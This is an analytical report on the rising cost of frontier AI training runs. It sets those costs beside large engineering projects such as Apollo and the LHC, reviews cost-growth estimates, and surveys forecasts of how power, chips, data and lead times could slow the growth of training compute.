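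Forecasters in a 2022 tournament expected much less spending. Roughly 30 superforecasters, chosen for their strong forecasting records, gave a median of 35 million dollars for the largest run by the end of 2024. They expected spending to double only every 8.4 years, reaching about 300 million dollars in 2050. Some argued that experiments lasting more than a few months were unwise, which would limit the cost of each one, or that developers would train many small parts separately. Others thought AI could make the economy grow so fast that almost any limit on spending would rise too.

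Hadshar noted that by 2023 actual spending had already passed the forecast for 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concluded that Cotra was close on spending growth, and that her large error was in how quickly algorithms would improve. This record supports her growth rate but not her cap, because spending has not yet reached it.

An error in the cap also matters less when spending is growing quickly. If spending doubles every two years, raising the cap from 0.4 to 4 per cent of GDP means spending reaches it about seven years later. If spending keeps growing at its recent pace of 3.5-fold a year, the delay is less than two years.

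### A national AI project at Apollo's scale

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an article for Epoch AI, asked what the US government could train if it pooled private computing resources and spent as much of GDP as the older projects did. They took 0.4 per cent for the Manhattan Project, or 122 billion dollars a year at 2025 GDP, and 0.8 per cent for NASA, or 244 billion. They then calculated what 244 billion a year would buy over three years:

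- Hardware gets 80 per cent of the money, or 195 billion dollars a year.
- Chips improve by a factor of 1.3 a year in computing per dollar, so three years of purchases are worth 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 years at first-year prices, or 779 billion dollars.
- Each dollar buys 22 billion operations a second, based on Nvidia's H100 chip.
- The run lasts 100 days, and the chips achieve 40 per cent of their maximum speed.
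- Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones doubles the speed.

Multiplying these gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho called this about 10,000 times the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, although by their GPT-4 figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ it is 5,700 times. A separate estimate from projected Nvidia sales gave 3 × 10²⁹, and Berg and Ho's headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ lies between the two.

The project would cost 732 billion dollars, or 2.4 per cent of a year's GDP. But if the chips last four years, the 100-day run would use up only about 40 billion dollars' worth of hardware, or 0.13 per cent of GDP. Whether the run exceeds Cotra's 1 per cent therefore depends on whether one counts the full price of the project or only the amortised cost of training.

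The schedule is the most outdated part of Berg and Ho's analysis. The government would have had to start spending in 2025 to finish by the end of 2027. They expected the project to be about two years ahead of the existing trend, so one that started in 2027 would finish roughly when the industry was due to reach the same size anyway. Better chips would give the later project about 70 per cent more computing for the same money, but that equals less than five months of growth at the fourfold yearly rate they assumed.

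The budget no longer looks exceptional either. Roeloffs reported in *U.S. AI Spending to Reach 2% of GDP* that American companies would spend about 2 per cent of GDP on AI in 2026. A national project would mainly combine resources that companies already had. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling alone would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power.

Their assumption about chip prices has held up better. They used a rate of 30 per cent a year. At Epoch AI's more recent rate of 49 per cent, the same money would buy only 18 per cent more computing.

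Berg and Ho's electricity estimate was probably too low. They calculated that a cluster equivalent to 27 million H100 chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, less than the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027. But they assumed that chips running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed draw 40 per cent of their maximum power, and in practice such chips draw considerably more. At full power the cluster would need about 18 gigawatts, twice the planned gas capacity.

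Berg and Ho also acknowledged that such large orders could push up chip prices and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply. They added that developers would need time for test runs between one size and the next, and that more money could not fully replace this time.

### Whether past projects reveal a ceiling

No country has found the limit on the share of its income it will spend on one project by trying to exceed it. The Manhattan Project's managers expected to spend 148 million dollars at first and ended up spending 2.2 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service, congressional leaders gave them almost a blank cheque in 1944 while knowing very little about the work. Their approval is therefore weak evidence of what legislators would pay for a project they understood. Apollo's funding peaked three years before the first landing, either because engineers had finished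 much of the development or because political support had weakened. Neither project's sponsor refused a request for 1 or 2 per cent of GDP.

The older projects also had unusual advantages. Both responded to a perceived threat from a foreign rival, had one clear goal, and produced something for the government's own use. Energy research had several competing goals and depended on private buyers, and its peak share of GDP was a quarter as large as theirs.

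Artemis, a second American Moon programme, can be roughly compared with Apollo, though rivalry plays a smaller part in it. The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* puts spending on Apollo up to the first landing at about 290 billion dollars at 2025 prices, and spending on Artemis at about 105 billion. Artemis can use technology that had to be invented for Apollo, which explains some of the difference. The American economy is also much larger now, so the difference is even greater as a share of national income.

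Sponsors can refuse projects that would take a far smaller share of national income than these. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider even though, at its final estimates, it would have taken less than 0.02 per cent of GDP a year. Shiltsev's affordability limit for colliders is likewise based on the particle physics budget rather than national income. How much a country will pay seems to depend much more on what it wants the project for than on its income.

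A government programme has to win its budget again each year, usually at the expense of other programmes or taxpayers. A company can borrow against future income, raise money from investors abroad, who draw on accumulated wealth as well as one year's earnings, and use any profit from one project to pay for the next. As long as there are customers, commercial spending could therefore exceed any share of GDP that voters have accepted.

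Suppose a company spends 300 billion dollars, about 1 per cent of US GDP, on a training run, and the model can compete for two years before a better one replaces it. To recover the cost with a 10 per cent annual return, the company must earn about 173 billion dollars a year after operating expenses. If running the model takes half of the revenue, sales must reach nearly 350 billion dollars a year. Investors who expected sales on that scale might finance the run without a national emergency. If they expected half as much, they would expect the company to lose money, even though a government could afford the same sum.

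## What AI training runs cost, beside the largest engineering projects

No training run with a published cost estimate has come close to 300 billion dollars. The most expensive one, which produced Grok 4 at Elon Musk's company xAI in 2025, cost about half a billion. Four American technology companies plan to spend more than 700 billion dollars in 2026, much of it on computers for AI. That is about 1,500 times the cost of the Grok 4 run, but it covers a year of spending by four companies rather than a single training run.

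### A run, a cluster and a year's investment

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at 40 million dollars and the price of the computers that trained it at 800 million. The lower figure is the *amortised training cost*, which is the value the hardware lost during the final run, plus electricity. The higher figure is the price of the *cluster*, the chips, servers and network cables that someone had to buy before training could start and that can be used again for other runs.

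A company's *capital spending* for a year covers every long-lasting thing it buys or builds. For a large technology company, this includes computers that answer users' questions, computers it rents to other businesses and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

A developer needs the amortised figure to work out whether a model can earn back its cost. A lender cares more about the price of the cluster, which the owner has to pay even if the model fails.

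### How researchers estimate the cost of a run

Cottier and colleagues studied 45 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. In their preferred method, they add the cost of the servers and network to the price of the chips. They then assume that the hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value each year, because newer chips offer more computing for the same money.

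Suppose a cluster costs 800 million dollars, its chips went on sale two years before the training run starts, and the run lasts three months. When the run starts, the hardware is worth about 420 million dollars. It loses about 8 per cent of that value, or 34 million dollars, during the run. Electricity adds a few million, which brings the total close to the estimate for GPT-4.

This method leaves out the 380 million dollars in value that the chips lost before the run began. That is reasonable if the owner used them for other work in those two years, but it understates the cost if the owner had just bought them at nearly full price. Prices of older chips may also fall more slowly than the method assumes. In the paper's price list, Nvidia's A100 chip cost 15,000 dollars in 2020 and 12,500 in 2022, a fall of 17 per cent, while the method assumes a fall of nearly half.

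As a check, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the hours each chip ran by the price of renting it from a cloud company, and got results about twice as high on average. They thought rental prices overstated the cost, since most leading developers own their hardware or negotiate private deals. The true cost may lie between the two estimates.

| What is growing | Growth factor a year since 2016 | 95% interval | Models |
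|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | 2.4 | 2.0–3.1 | 45 |
| The same, without Google's own chips | 2.9 | 2.3–3.8 | 23 |
| Cost at cloud rental prices | 2.6 | 2.1–3.2 | 40 |
| Purchase price of the hardware | 2.5 | 2.0–3.0 | 40 |

Google does not sell its chips, so they have no market price. Cottier and colleagues estimated that one of the later versions cost about 2,200 dollars to make, and that a commercial chip of equal performance would have sold for about 12,100 dollars. They used a figure of roughly 5,200 dollars. Partly for this reason, they considered their estimates accurate only to within a factor of five for models trained on Google's chips, compared with a factor of three or four for other models.

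The growth rate is more reliable than any single cost estimate. Random errors tend to cancel across dozens of models, and costs rose so much over the period that even a threefold error in one model's estimate hardly changes the growth rate. An error that grew over time would be more serious. For example, if large developers now get much bigger discounts than they did in 2016, true costs have risen more slowly than the estimates.

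For four models, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of development, including experiments and staff. Staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the total, hardware for 47 to 65 per cent and energy for 2 to 6 per cent. Including experiments raised their estimate of GPT-4's hardware cost to 90 million dollars. To estimate its staff cost, they had to guess how much time each of its 284 listed contributors had spent on it and how much those people earned.

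Development may since have come to use more computing relative to the final run. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the whole effort took 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run. More recently, Epoch AI found that companies use many times as much computing on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on final runs.

If costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year, Cottier and colleagues calculated, the largest runs would cost more than 1 billion dollars by 2027.

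### Whether the trend has held

Epoch AI maintains a table of estimated training costs and still gives the growth rate as 2.4 times a year. These are some of the models that held the record for training cost. AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five played games, and the other three work mainly with language.

| Model | Published | Cost, millions of 2023 dollars | Average growth factor a year since the row above |
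|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 0.6 | |
| OpenAI Five | December 2019 | 4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 50 | 1.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 11 |

From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, the record training cost rose more than 800-fold in under eight years, or 2.4 times a year. At that rate, it would have grown from GPT-4's cost to about 300 million dollars by July 2025, so Grok 4 was above the trend. A year earlier, the record was 50 million dollars, well below the trend value of about 130 million. Whether costs have recently grown faster or slower than before therefore depends on the estimate for Grok 4.

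Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, equivalent to 100,000 chips running for 102 days. At a rental price of about 2 dollars an hour, that comes to 490 million dollars. A calculation based on depreciation and electricity costs gave the same total. Both calculations use the same estimate of chip-hours, which relies on vague public statements by xAI, so their agreement doesn't make that estimate more reliable.

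Other rows in the cost table are also doubtful. It lists Google's FLAN 137B at 200,000 dollars and GPT-3.5 at 5 million, although GPT-3.5 used only 30 per cent more computing. If both figures were right, each operation would have cost about 19 times as much for GPT-3.5, though the two models were published little more than a year apart.

The larger problem is missing data. As of December 2026, the cost table had no entry later than Grok 4, and none for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run by compute, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. No public estimate of training compute appears to exist for any of the closed frontier models of 2026. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg plots the record cost from Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and finds it still at about Grok 4's level, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. The line is flat because companies stopped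 disclosing enough to estimate costs, so it shows little about whether their spending kept rising.

Release dates don't reliably indicate training costs. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. A better model can come from a smaller run, so recent gains in capability don't prove that training costs have kept rising.

Some developer has quite possibly already spent more than 1 billion dollars on a single training run, as Cottier and colleagues expected. Outsiders cannot confirm this, but company budgets offer indirect evidence. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. In all of 2023 it spent 433 million, less than the estimated cost of Grok 4's final run. At the 2026 rate, Anthropic could pay for a 1-billion-dollar run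 with about 2.5 per cent of a year's computing budget. Epoch AI also reported that OpenAI has committed to spending about 50 billion dollars on computing in 2026.

Predictions from inside the industry are hard to check for the same reason. In April 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected that developers would probably spend close to 1 billion dollars on a single run that year, and up to 10 billion within two years. The most expensive 2024 model in Epoch AI's table cost 50 million. Amodei may have overestimated how fast spending would grow, counted more than the amortised cost of the final run, or had in mind a model that the table omits.

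### Larger clusters, cheaper computing and longer runs

Epoch AI's dashboard gives a faster growth rate for training costs than its cost table does, 3.5 times a year instead of 2.4. Starting from Grok 4, these rates lead to runs costing about 6 billion and 3 billion dollars respectively by July 2027. The higher rate is easier to reconcile with the growth of training compute since 2020, which can be split as follows:

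training compute = value of the hardware in use × computing speed per dollar of hardware × length of the run

| | Growth factor a year | Period | Range | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 | since 2020 | 4–6 | 100% |
| Length of the run | 1.4 | since 2020 | 1.3–1.5 | 21% |
| Computing speed per dollar | 1.49 | since 2023 | about 1.25–1.5 | 25% |
| Value of the hardware in use | 2.4 | what remains | about 1.8–3.7 | 54% |

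Dividing 5 by the other two factors leaves 2.4 for hardware, close to the 2.5 that Cottier and colleagues found for purchase prices since 2016. Longer runs also add to spending, and multiplying 2.4 by the growth in run length gives 3.4, nearly the dashboard's 3.5.

The ranges for compute and run length are 90 per cent intervals. The range for speed per dollar combines the dashboard's figure with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.35 (interval 1.25 to 1.47). The range for hardware combines the most extreme values of the other three, so it is probably too wide. Even so, spending on larger clusters and longer runs accounts for 70 to 90 per cent of the growth in compute.

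Comparing GPT-4 with Grok 4 gives a similar result. Compute rose 24-fold and cost rose 12.5-fold, so higher spending accounts for 80 per cent of the growth in compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Computing per dollar rose 1.9-fold in a little over two years, or about 1.3-fold a year.

Some of the growth could come from a fourth factor, *utilisation*, which is the share of a chip's maximum speed that developers use. Epoch AI found that it may have improved by a factor of 1.1 a year, but that estimate comes from only 22 models, and its uncertainty range includes no improvement. If the estimate is right, the growth factor for hardware value falls from 2.4 to about 2.2.

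Chips also improve less evenly than a smooth yearly rate suggests. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A developer that bought its cluster just before that change would have paid almost twice as much for the same computing power as one that bought soon afterwards.

### The price of a data centre

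The computers for the largest runs now fill whole data centres. Epoch AI estimates that a typical data centre with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment costs 38 billion dollars to build and equip. With that cost spread over the life of the equipment and buildings, and running costs included, Epoch AI puts the total at 8.5 million dollars per megawatt a year. At that rate, using the whole site for a 100-day run would cost about 2.3 billion dollars.

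These estimates are for a hypothetical site. An earlier Epoch AI estimate for such a site put the construction cost at 44 billion, including 30 billion for computing hardware. Epoch AI put the cost of an actual site, the 1.1-gigawatt New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic, at 35 billion. The two measures of power differ because a site's total includes cooling and other equipment as well as computers.

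Existing sites could handle much larger runs than Grok 4's. By November 2026 the largest known AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100 chips. If it ran as efficiently as the machines that trained Grok 4, it could repeat that run in about a week, or complete one 15 times as large in 100 days. The owner might prefer to divide the site among experiments, smaller models and paying customers.

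### Capital spending in 2026

The four largest spenders have mostly raised their plans during the year. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiled their forecasts.

| Capital spending planned for 2026, billions of dollars | January | October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | at least 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
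| Total | at least 640 | 720–740 |

Most of the increase in planned spending came early in the year. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) put the total at about 650 billion dollars in February, and Yahoo Finance's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026) put it at 725 billion after the first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans again. Microsoft cut 5 billion from its forecast in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, also reported that Microsoft still had more demand than it could supply.

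By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies spent over 210 billion dollars in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, gives 207 billion. Almost all of the difference is in the Amazon figure, in which Fitzgerald includes equipment on long leases.

The total includes some spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for only 65 per cent of the company's capital spending in the third quarter. The total also leaves out other companies investing in AI, such as SpaceX, which now owns xAI and planned to invest 88 billion dollars in 2026. Epoch AI put AI capital spending by all companies at close to 1 trillion dollars a year.

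Only a small part of this pays for training the best models. Epoch AI estimated that most AI computing does not go to the leading developers. Those developers use most of their share to serve customers and run experiments, and only a small fraction of it for final training runs.

### Beside the LHC, the A380 and Apollo

The table gives these costs in 2025 dollars, adjusted using US consumer prices, except for the technology companies' spending, which is in 2026 dollars. It also gives each total as a share of US GDP at the time, to provide a common scale, although Europeans paid for most of the LHC, the ELT and the A380.

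| | What the figure covers | Billions of dollars | Total as a share of one year's US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Amortised cost of the final run | 0.5 | 0.002% |
| ELT | Construction, by European accounting | 1.6 | 0.005% |
| LHC, if built from nothing | Total project cost, from Shiltsev's formula | 19 | 0.08% |
| Airbus A380 | Development | 30–40 | 0.1–0.2% |
| Manhattan Project | Whole programme | 33 | about 1% |
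| New Carlisle AI data centre | Building and equipment | 35 | 0.1% |
| Apollo | Whole programme | 150–330 | about 3% |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | Capital spending in 2026 | 720–740 | 2.3% |

Some of these figures are rough. The A380 range is based on Airbus's figure of 15 billion euros and the outside estimate of 25 billion dollars, with the assumption that the company spent the money around 2005. The Apollo range covers different price indexes, and totals with and without buildings and salaries.

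The New Carlisle data centre cost about as much as the Manhattan Project in constant dollars, but only a tenth as much relative to GDP. The LHC and the ELT are better comparisons, because all three are single installations that their owners had to pay for before using. By that comparison, a frontier cluster already costs more than any scientific machine built so far. It also wears out sooner. CERN expects to have run the LHC for about 32 years by 2041, so its cost works out to 0.6 billion dollars a year. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years. If the whole New Carlisle site lasted only that long, it would cost nearly 6 billion dollars a year, though the buildings should outlast the servers.

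Grok 4's 0.5 billion dollars is the cost of using a machine for a few months, while the LHC's 19 billion is the price of the machine itself, so comparing them directly is misleading. Spread over its working life, the LHC's price comes to 0.6 billion dollars a year, or about 0.16 billion for 100 days, excluding electricity and staff. The training run cost about three times as much.

Airbus's spending on the A380 covered design and testing, so the closest equivalent is the full cost of developing an AI model. If all the computing behind Grok 4 cost 4 to 10 times as much as the final run, and staff made up 40 per cent of the total, developing the model would have cost 3 to 8 billion dollars, well below the A380's 30 to 40 billion. But Airbus hoped to sell its aircraft for decades, while an AI developer may have to replace its model within a year or two.

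The technology companies' yearly capital spending is far larger than that of any of the older projects. At 2.3 per cent of GDP, it is almost six times the share that the Manhattan Project or Apollo took in its peak year. But an industry is investing this money in hundreds of sites, so the railway and telecommunications booms are fairer comparisons than a single government programme. If Amazon's cloud business accounts for 65 per cent of the 220 billion dollars the company plans to spend in 2026, the cloud business alone will spend about 0.45 per cent of US GDP that year, slightly more than Apollo did at its peak.

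A single training run still costs far less than the largest engineering projects, even allowing for undisclosed runs. A run that filled a gigawatt data centre for 100 days would cost 2.3 billion dollars, about an eighth as much as the LHC or 7 per cent as much as the Manhattan Project. If the cost of the largest run grew 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's, it would match the Manhattan Project's 33 billion dollars in late 2028. At 2.4-fold a year, it would do so in the spring of 2030.

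## Forecasts of how the growth of AI training runs could slow or end

The cost of the largest training run cannot keep growing severalfold a year, so the simplest forecast calculates when it would reach an implausible sum. One per cent of US GDP, where Cotra capped spending, is about 305 billion dollars at Berg and Ho's figure for 2025. If the largest run costs C0 and its cost grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches that level after

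years = log(305 billion / C0) / log(g)

The table starts in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4 after a run that cost an estimated 0.5 billion dollars.

| Cost of the largest run in July 2025 | Growing 2 times a year | 2.4 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 billion dollars | 2035 | 2033 | 2032 |
| 0.5 billion | 2034 | 2032 | 2031 |
| 1 billion | 2033 | 2032 | 2030 |
| 5 billion | 2031 | 2030 | 2029 |

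Doubling the starting cost brings the date forward by only 8 to 12 months. A tenfold error in that cost moves the date by two to three years, about as much as assuming that costs triple each year when they actually double. Outsiders can therefore estimate the date without knowing what companies paid for undisclosed runs in 2026, provided they have the growth rate roughly right.

Whether the limit applies to the run or to the cluster matters more, because the cluster costs about 15 times as much as a 100-day run. If runs stayed at 100 days and their cost grew 2.4-fold a year from that of Grok 4's run, the cluster would cost 1 per cent of GDP in late 2029, three years before the run did.

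### Two early warnings

In 2023 Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher, warned that the hardware cost of training one frontier model could in theory exceed US GDP around the mid-2030s. Meyer (2024) reported the warning in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* and said that costs were roughly tripling each year. The one recent cost estimate available, for Grok 4, fits Heim's projection, since tripling it every year would reach US GDP in mid-2035. Heim did not expect anyone to spend that much, and said that even a run costing 1 per cent of GDP would have to produce a very capable model.

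Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, started from a much steeper trend, in which the computing used by the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than 11-fold a year. They calculated that if this continued and the price of computing stayed constant, training the largest model would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. Doubling the computing available per dollar every two years would delay this only until May 2027. They also estimated that by the end of 2025 one model would need every AI chip in the world's cloud data centres for three years, and that ten times as many chips would postpone this by only one year.

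When growth is that fast, even a large error in the spending threshold has little effect on the forecast date. Lohn and Musser put Apollo's cost at 2.2 per cent of GDP a year and expected AI to pass that level in October 2024. The 2.2 per cent figure was actually Apollo's peak share of federal spending. Using the correct figure of 0.4 per cent of GDP would have made the forecast date about eight months earlier.

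They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not done so already. They were right. Had the trend continued, a record model in July 2025 would have used about a thousand times as much computing as Grok 4 did. But growth did not stop; it slowed to about fivefold a year. They had also called communication between chips arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and cited experts who doubted that developers could split the work among many more chips. Their example was a model trained on 4,480 chips, whereas Grok 4 was trained on the equivalent of 100,000.

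### Power, chips, data and latency

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in 2024, estimates how large a training run could be by 2030 under four physical limits. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest run of 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 400 times as many as Grok 4's training took.

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest possible run, in operations |
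|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | equivalent to 20–400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI calculated the power a 2030 training run would need by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose cluster required 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computing. Chips would be four times as efficient by then, less precise arithmetic would double the work done per watt, and the run would last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, leaving the run needing about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. Developers cannot keep reducing precision or lengthening runs, so beyond that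 size, power would grow more nearly in proportion to computing.

Developers usually increase a model's size along with the amount of text it learns from, so data could run short. The largest known datasets held about 15 trillion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the indexed web holds about 500 trillion. Training on all of it would use 30 times as much data, which would allow a model 30 times as large and therefore 900 times the computing. Epoch AI's range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much data images, video and audio can add.

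*Latency* is the delay in calculating results and passing them between chips. A model learns from its data in batches and must finish one before starting the next, so a run cannot be shorter than the number of batches multiplied by the minimum time each one takes. Larger models have more layers to work through in sequence, so each batch takes longer.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chips the most likely obstacles. It did not try to determine whether anyone would pay for such a run. Owen (2025), in *What will AI look like in 2030?*, reached a similar conclusion a year later and judged that each obstacle could be overcome. Construction has kept pace so far. A run of that size would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents, 13 times the capacity of the largest data centre in November 2026. According to Epoch AI's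 *AI scaling*, the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that rate one site could hold enough chips by early 2029.

Leading developers have also increased their computing capacity by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which cannot continue for long. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of AI computing capacity in 2025. If their capacity grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, the recent rate for newly sold chips, they would be using all the world's capacity by about 2028. After that, their capacity could grow no faster than the chip industry's output allowed.

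### Longer projects and longer runs

A year after the limits study, Epoch AI argued in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that growth would slow before physical supplies ran out, because larger projects take longer to build. It estimated that renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands takes half a year, building a new data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in computing adds roughly a year to the wait.

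Investors are also likely to fund one step at a time, waiting to see how much revenue the resulting models bring in before deciding on the next. A longer wait for each result therefore slows the whole sequence. If the mid-2025 trend had continued, OpenAI's stock of computing would have reached a trillion dollars in value around 2030. Epoch AI's central estimate moved this to about 2035.

That estimate depends heavily on how the delays are added up. OpenAI's 15 billion dollars is fewer than two tenfold steps from a trillion, so adding one year for each step would delay the cluster by only about two years. Epoch AI reached five years by letting the delays accumulate, and acknowledged that the true effect might be smaller. xAI, for example, built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days.

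Spending has not slowed yet. The forecast assumed that OpenAI's computing grew 2.2-fold a year, but according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the company's president testified that it would spend three times as much on computing in 2026 as in 2025. The forecast could still be right, because it allowed for training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two while developers moved more of their chips to training.

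Longer runs will probably stop contributing to the growth of training compute sooner. A developer that trains for too long finishes with outdated chips and methods, and Epoch AI put the economic limit at about nine months. If runs keep getting 1.4 times longer each year, as they have recently, they would reach that limit around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. Training compute would then grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, unless developers added chips faster.

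The philosopher Toby Ord also expects a change around then, for a different reason. In early 2026, in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Much recent progress came from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks whose answers a computer can check. Ord thought developers could increase the computing used for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched the amount used for *pre-training*, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

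The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds relatively little compute because reinforcement learning starts as a small part of the total. If pre-training uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 10, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 110 to 200. Another tenfold increase raises it to 1,100. Ord allowed that a new method might restart growth, as new techniques did several times with accelerators.

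### How slower computing would delay better models

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a slowdown in compute growth would affect AI capabilities. It uses the *time horizon*, a measure from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take.

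In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. Researchers improve A by running experiments, which use an amount of computing E:

dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ

A positive β means that ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Slower growth in computing therefore slows progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. The time horizon and computing both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues inferred from this that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of computing would halve that of the time horizon.

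As a check, they compared models of different sizes within each of two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, so that the algorithms were nearly constant. On a logarithmic plot, the time horizon rose with computing in roughly straight lines, but levelled off slightly for the largest models. They did not consider evidence from two families decisive.

They then applied OpenAI's projections, in which computing power grows at nearly the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models would not complete one-month tasks half the time until 2033, instead of 2029. The delay for 80 per cent reliability is seven years, because that milestone comes later, so more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period.

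The dates are already doubtful because Whitfill and colleagues used a time horizon that doubled every seven months, while METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. At the faster pace, the milestones should come earlier. The faster pace is also evidence against strict proportionality, unless growth in computing for research sped up by as much.

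The main dispute is whether algorithms would keep improving without more computing. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a LessWrong post, argues that even if AI investment stopped rising as a share of GDP, better algorithms would multiply effective computing by 3 a year and better chips by 1.4, for a combined tenfold increase every 1.6 years. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the factor of 3 would shrink as experiments stopped growing. Their model also rules out a burst of progress from AI systems that do research with little extra computing. If such systems worked, the delays could be much shorter.

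### Costs that rise with the size of a cluster

A cluster's cost-capacity exponent is close to 1 because its chips are identical, but failures raise it. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. A single failed chip can stop the whole run, because all the chips work on the same batch.

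At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop every half hour, and one of a million every three minutes. If each interruption wasted ten minutes, Meta's cluster would lose about 5 per cent of its time and the 100,000-chip cluster a third. Developers of larger clusters therefore need faster recovery, spare chips or software that works around faults. Developers have published little about how often their clusters fail, but in Epoch AI's data utilisation has not declined as runs have grown.

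Communication adds a smaller penalty. In the network design Epoch AI studied, each doubling of the number of groups of chips that must combine their results adds 10 microseconds to each exchange. Going from 16 groups to 32, for example, raises the delay from about 50 microseconds to 60. The delay therefore rises slowly as groups are added, but a training run repeats these exchanges a very large number of times.

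Power is more likely to cause a sharp increase in cost. Epoch AI estimated that building gas plants to power all their chips would add only about 20 per cent to developers' hardware costs, rising to 40 per cent by 2030 because computing per dollar improves faster than computing per watt. But developers cannot get a quick grid connection by paying more. New transmission lines typically take about ten years, new power plants wait an average of five years to be connected, and transformers can take two years to arrive. A developer that needs 5 gigawatts in one place may be unable to get that much power when it wants it.

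Training across several sites avoids part of this problem, and developers already do it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 among models trained on more than one cluster. Distance is a weak constraint, since data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of cable could combine their results in 0.11 seconds, or about 240 million times in 300 days. The amount of data matters more, because a single current switch would need about five seconds to transmit each update of a model with 16 trillion parameters. Operators can add more switches and cables, at a cost Epoch AI considered modest beside the price of the chips.

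### What the extra computing buys

The error a model makes in predicting its training data falls as a *power law* in computing:

error = a × C^(−α)

Here a is a constant and C is training compute. Ord told the 80,000 Hours podcast that halving the remaining error takes about a million times as much compute, which implies that α is about 0.05. At that value, ten times the compute reduces the error by 11 per cent. A developer whose compute grew fivefold a year would halve the error in under nine years, while one whose compute grew 1.5-fold a year would take 34 years.

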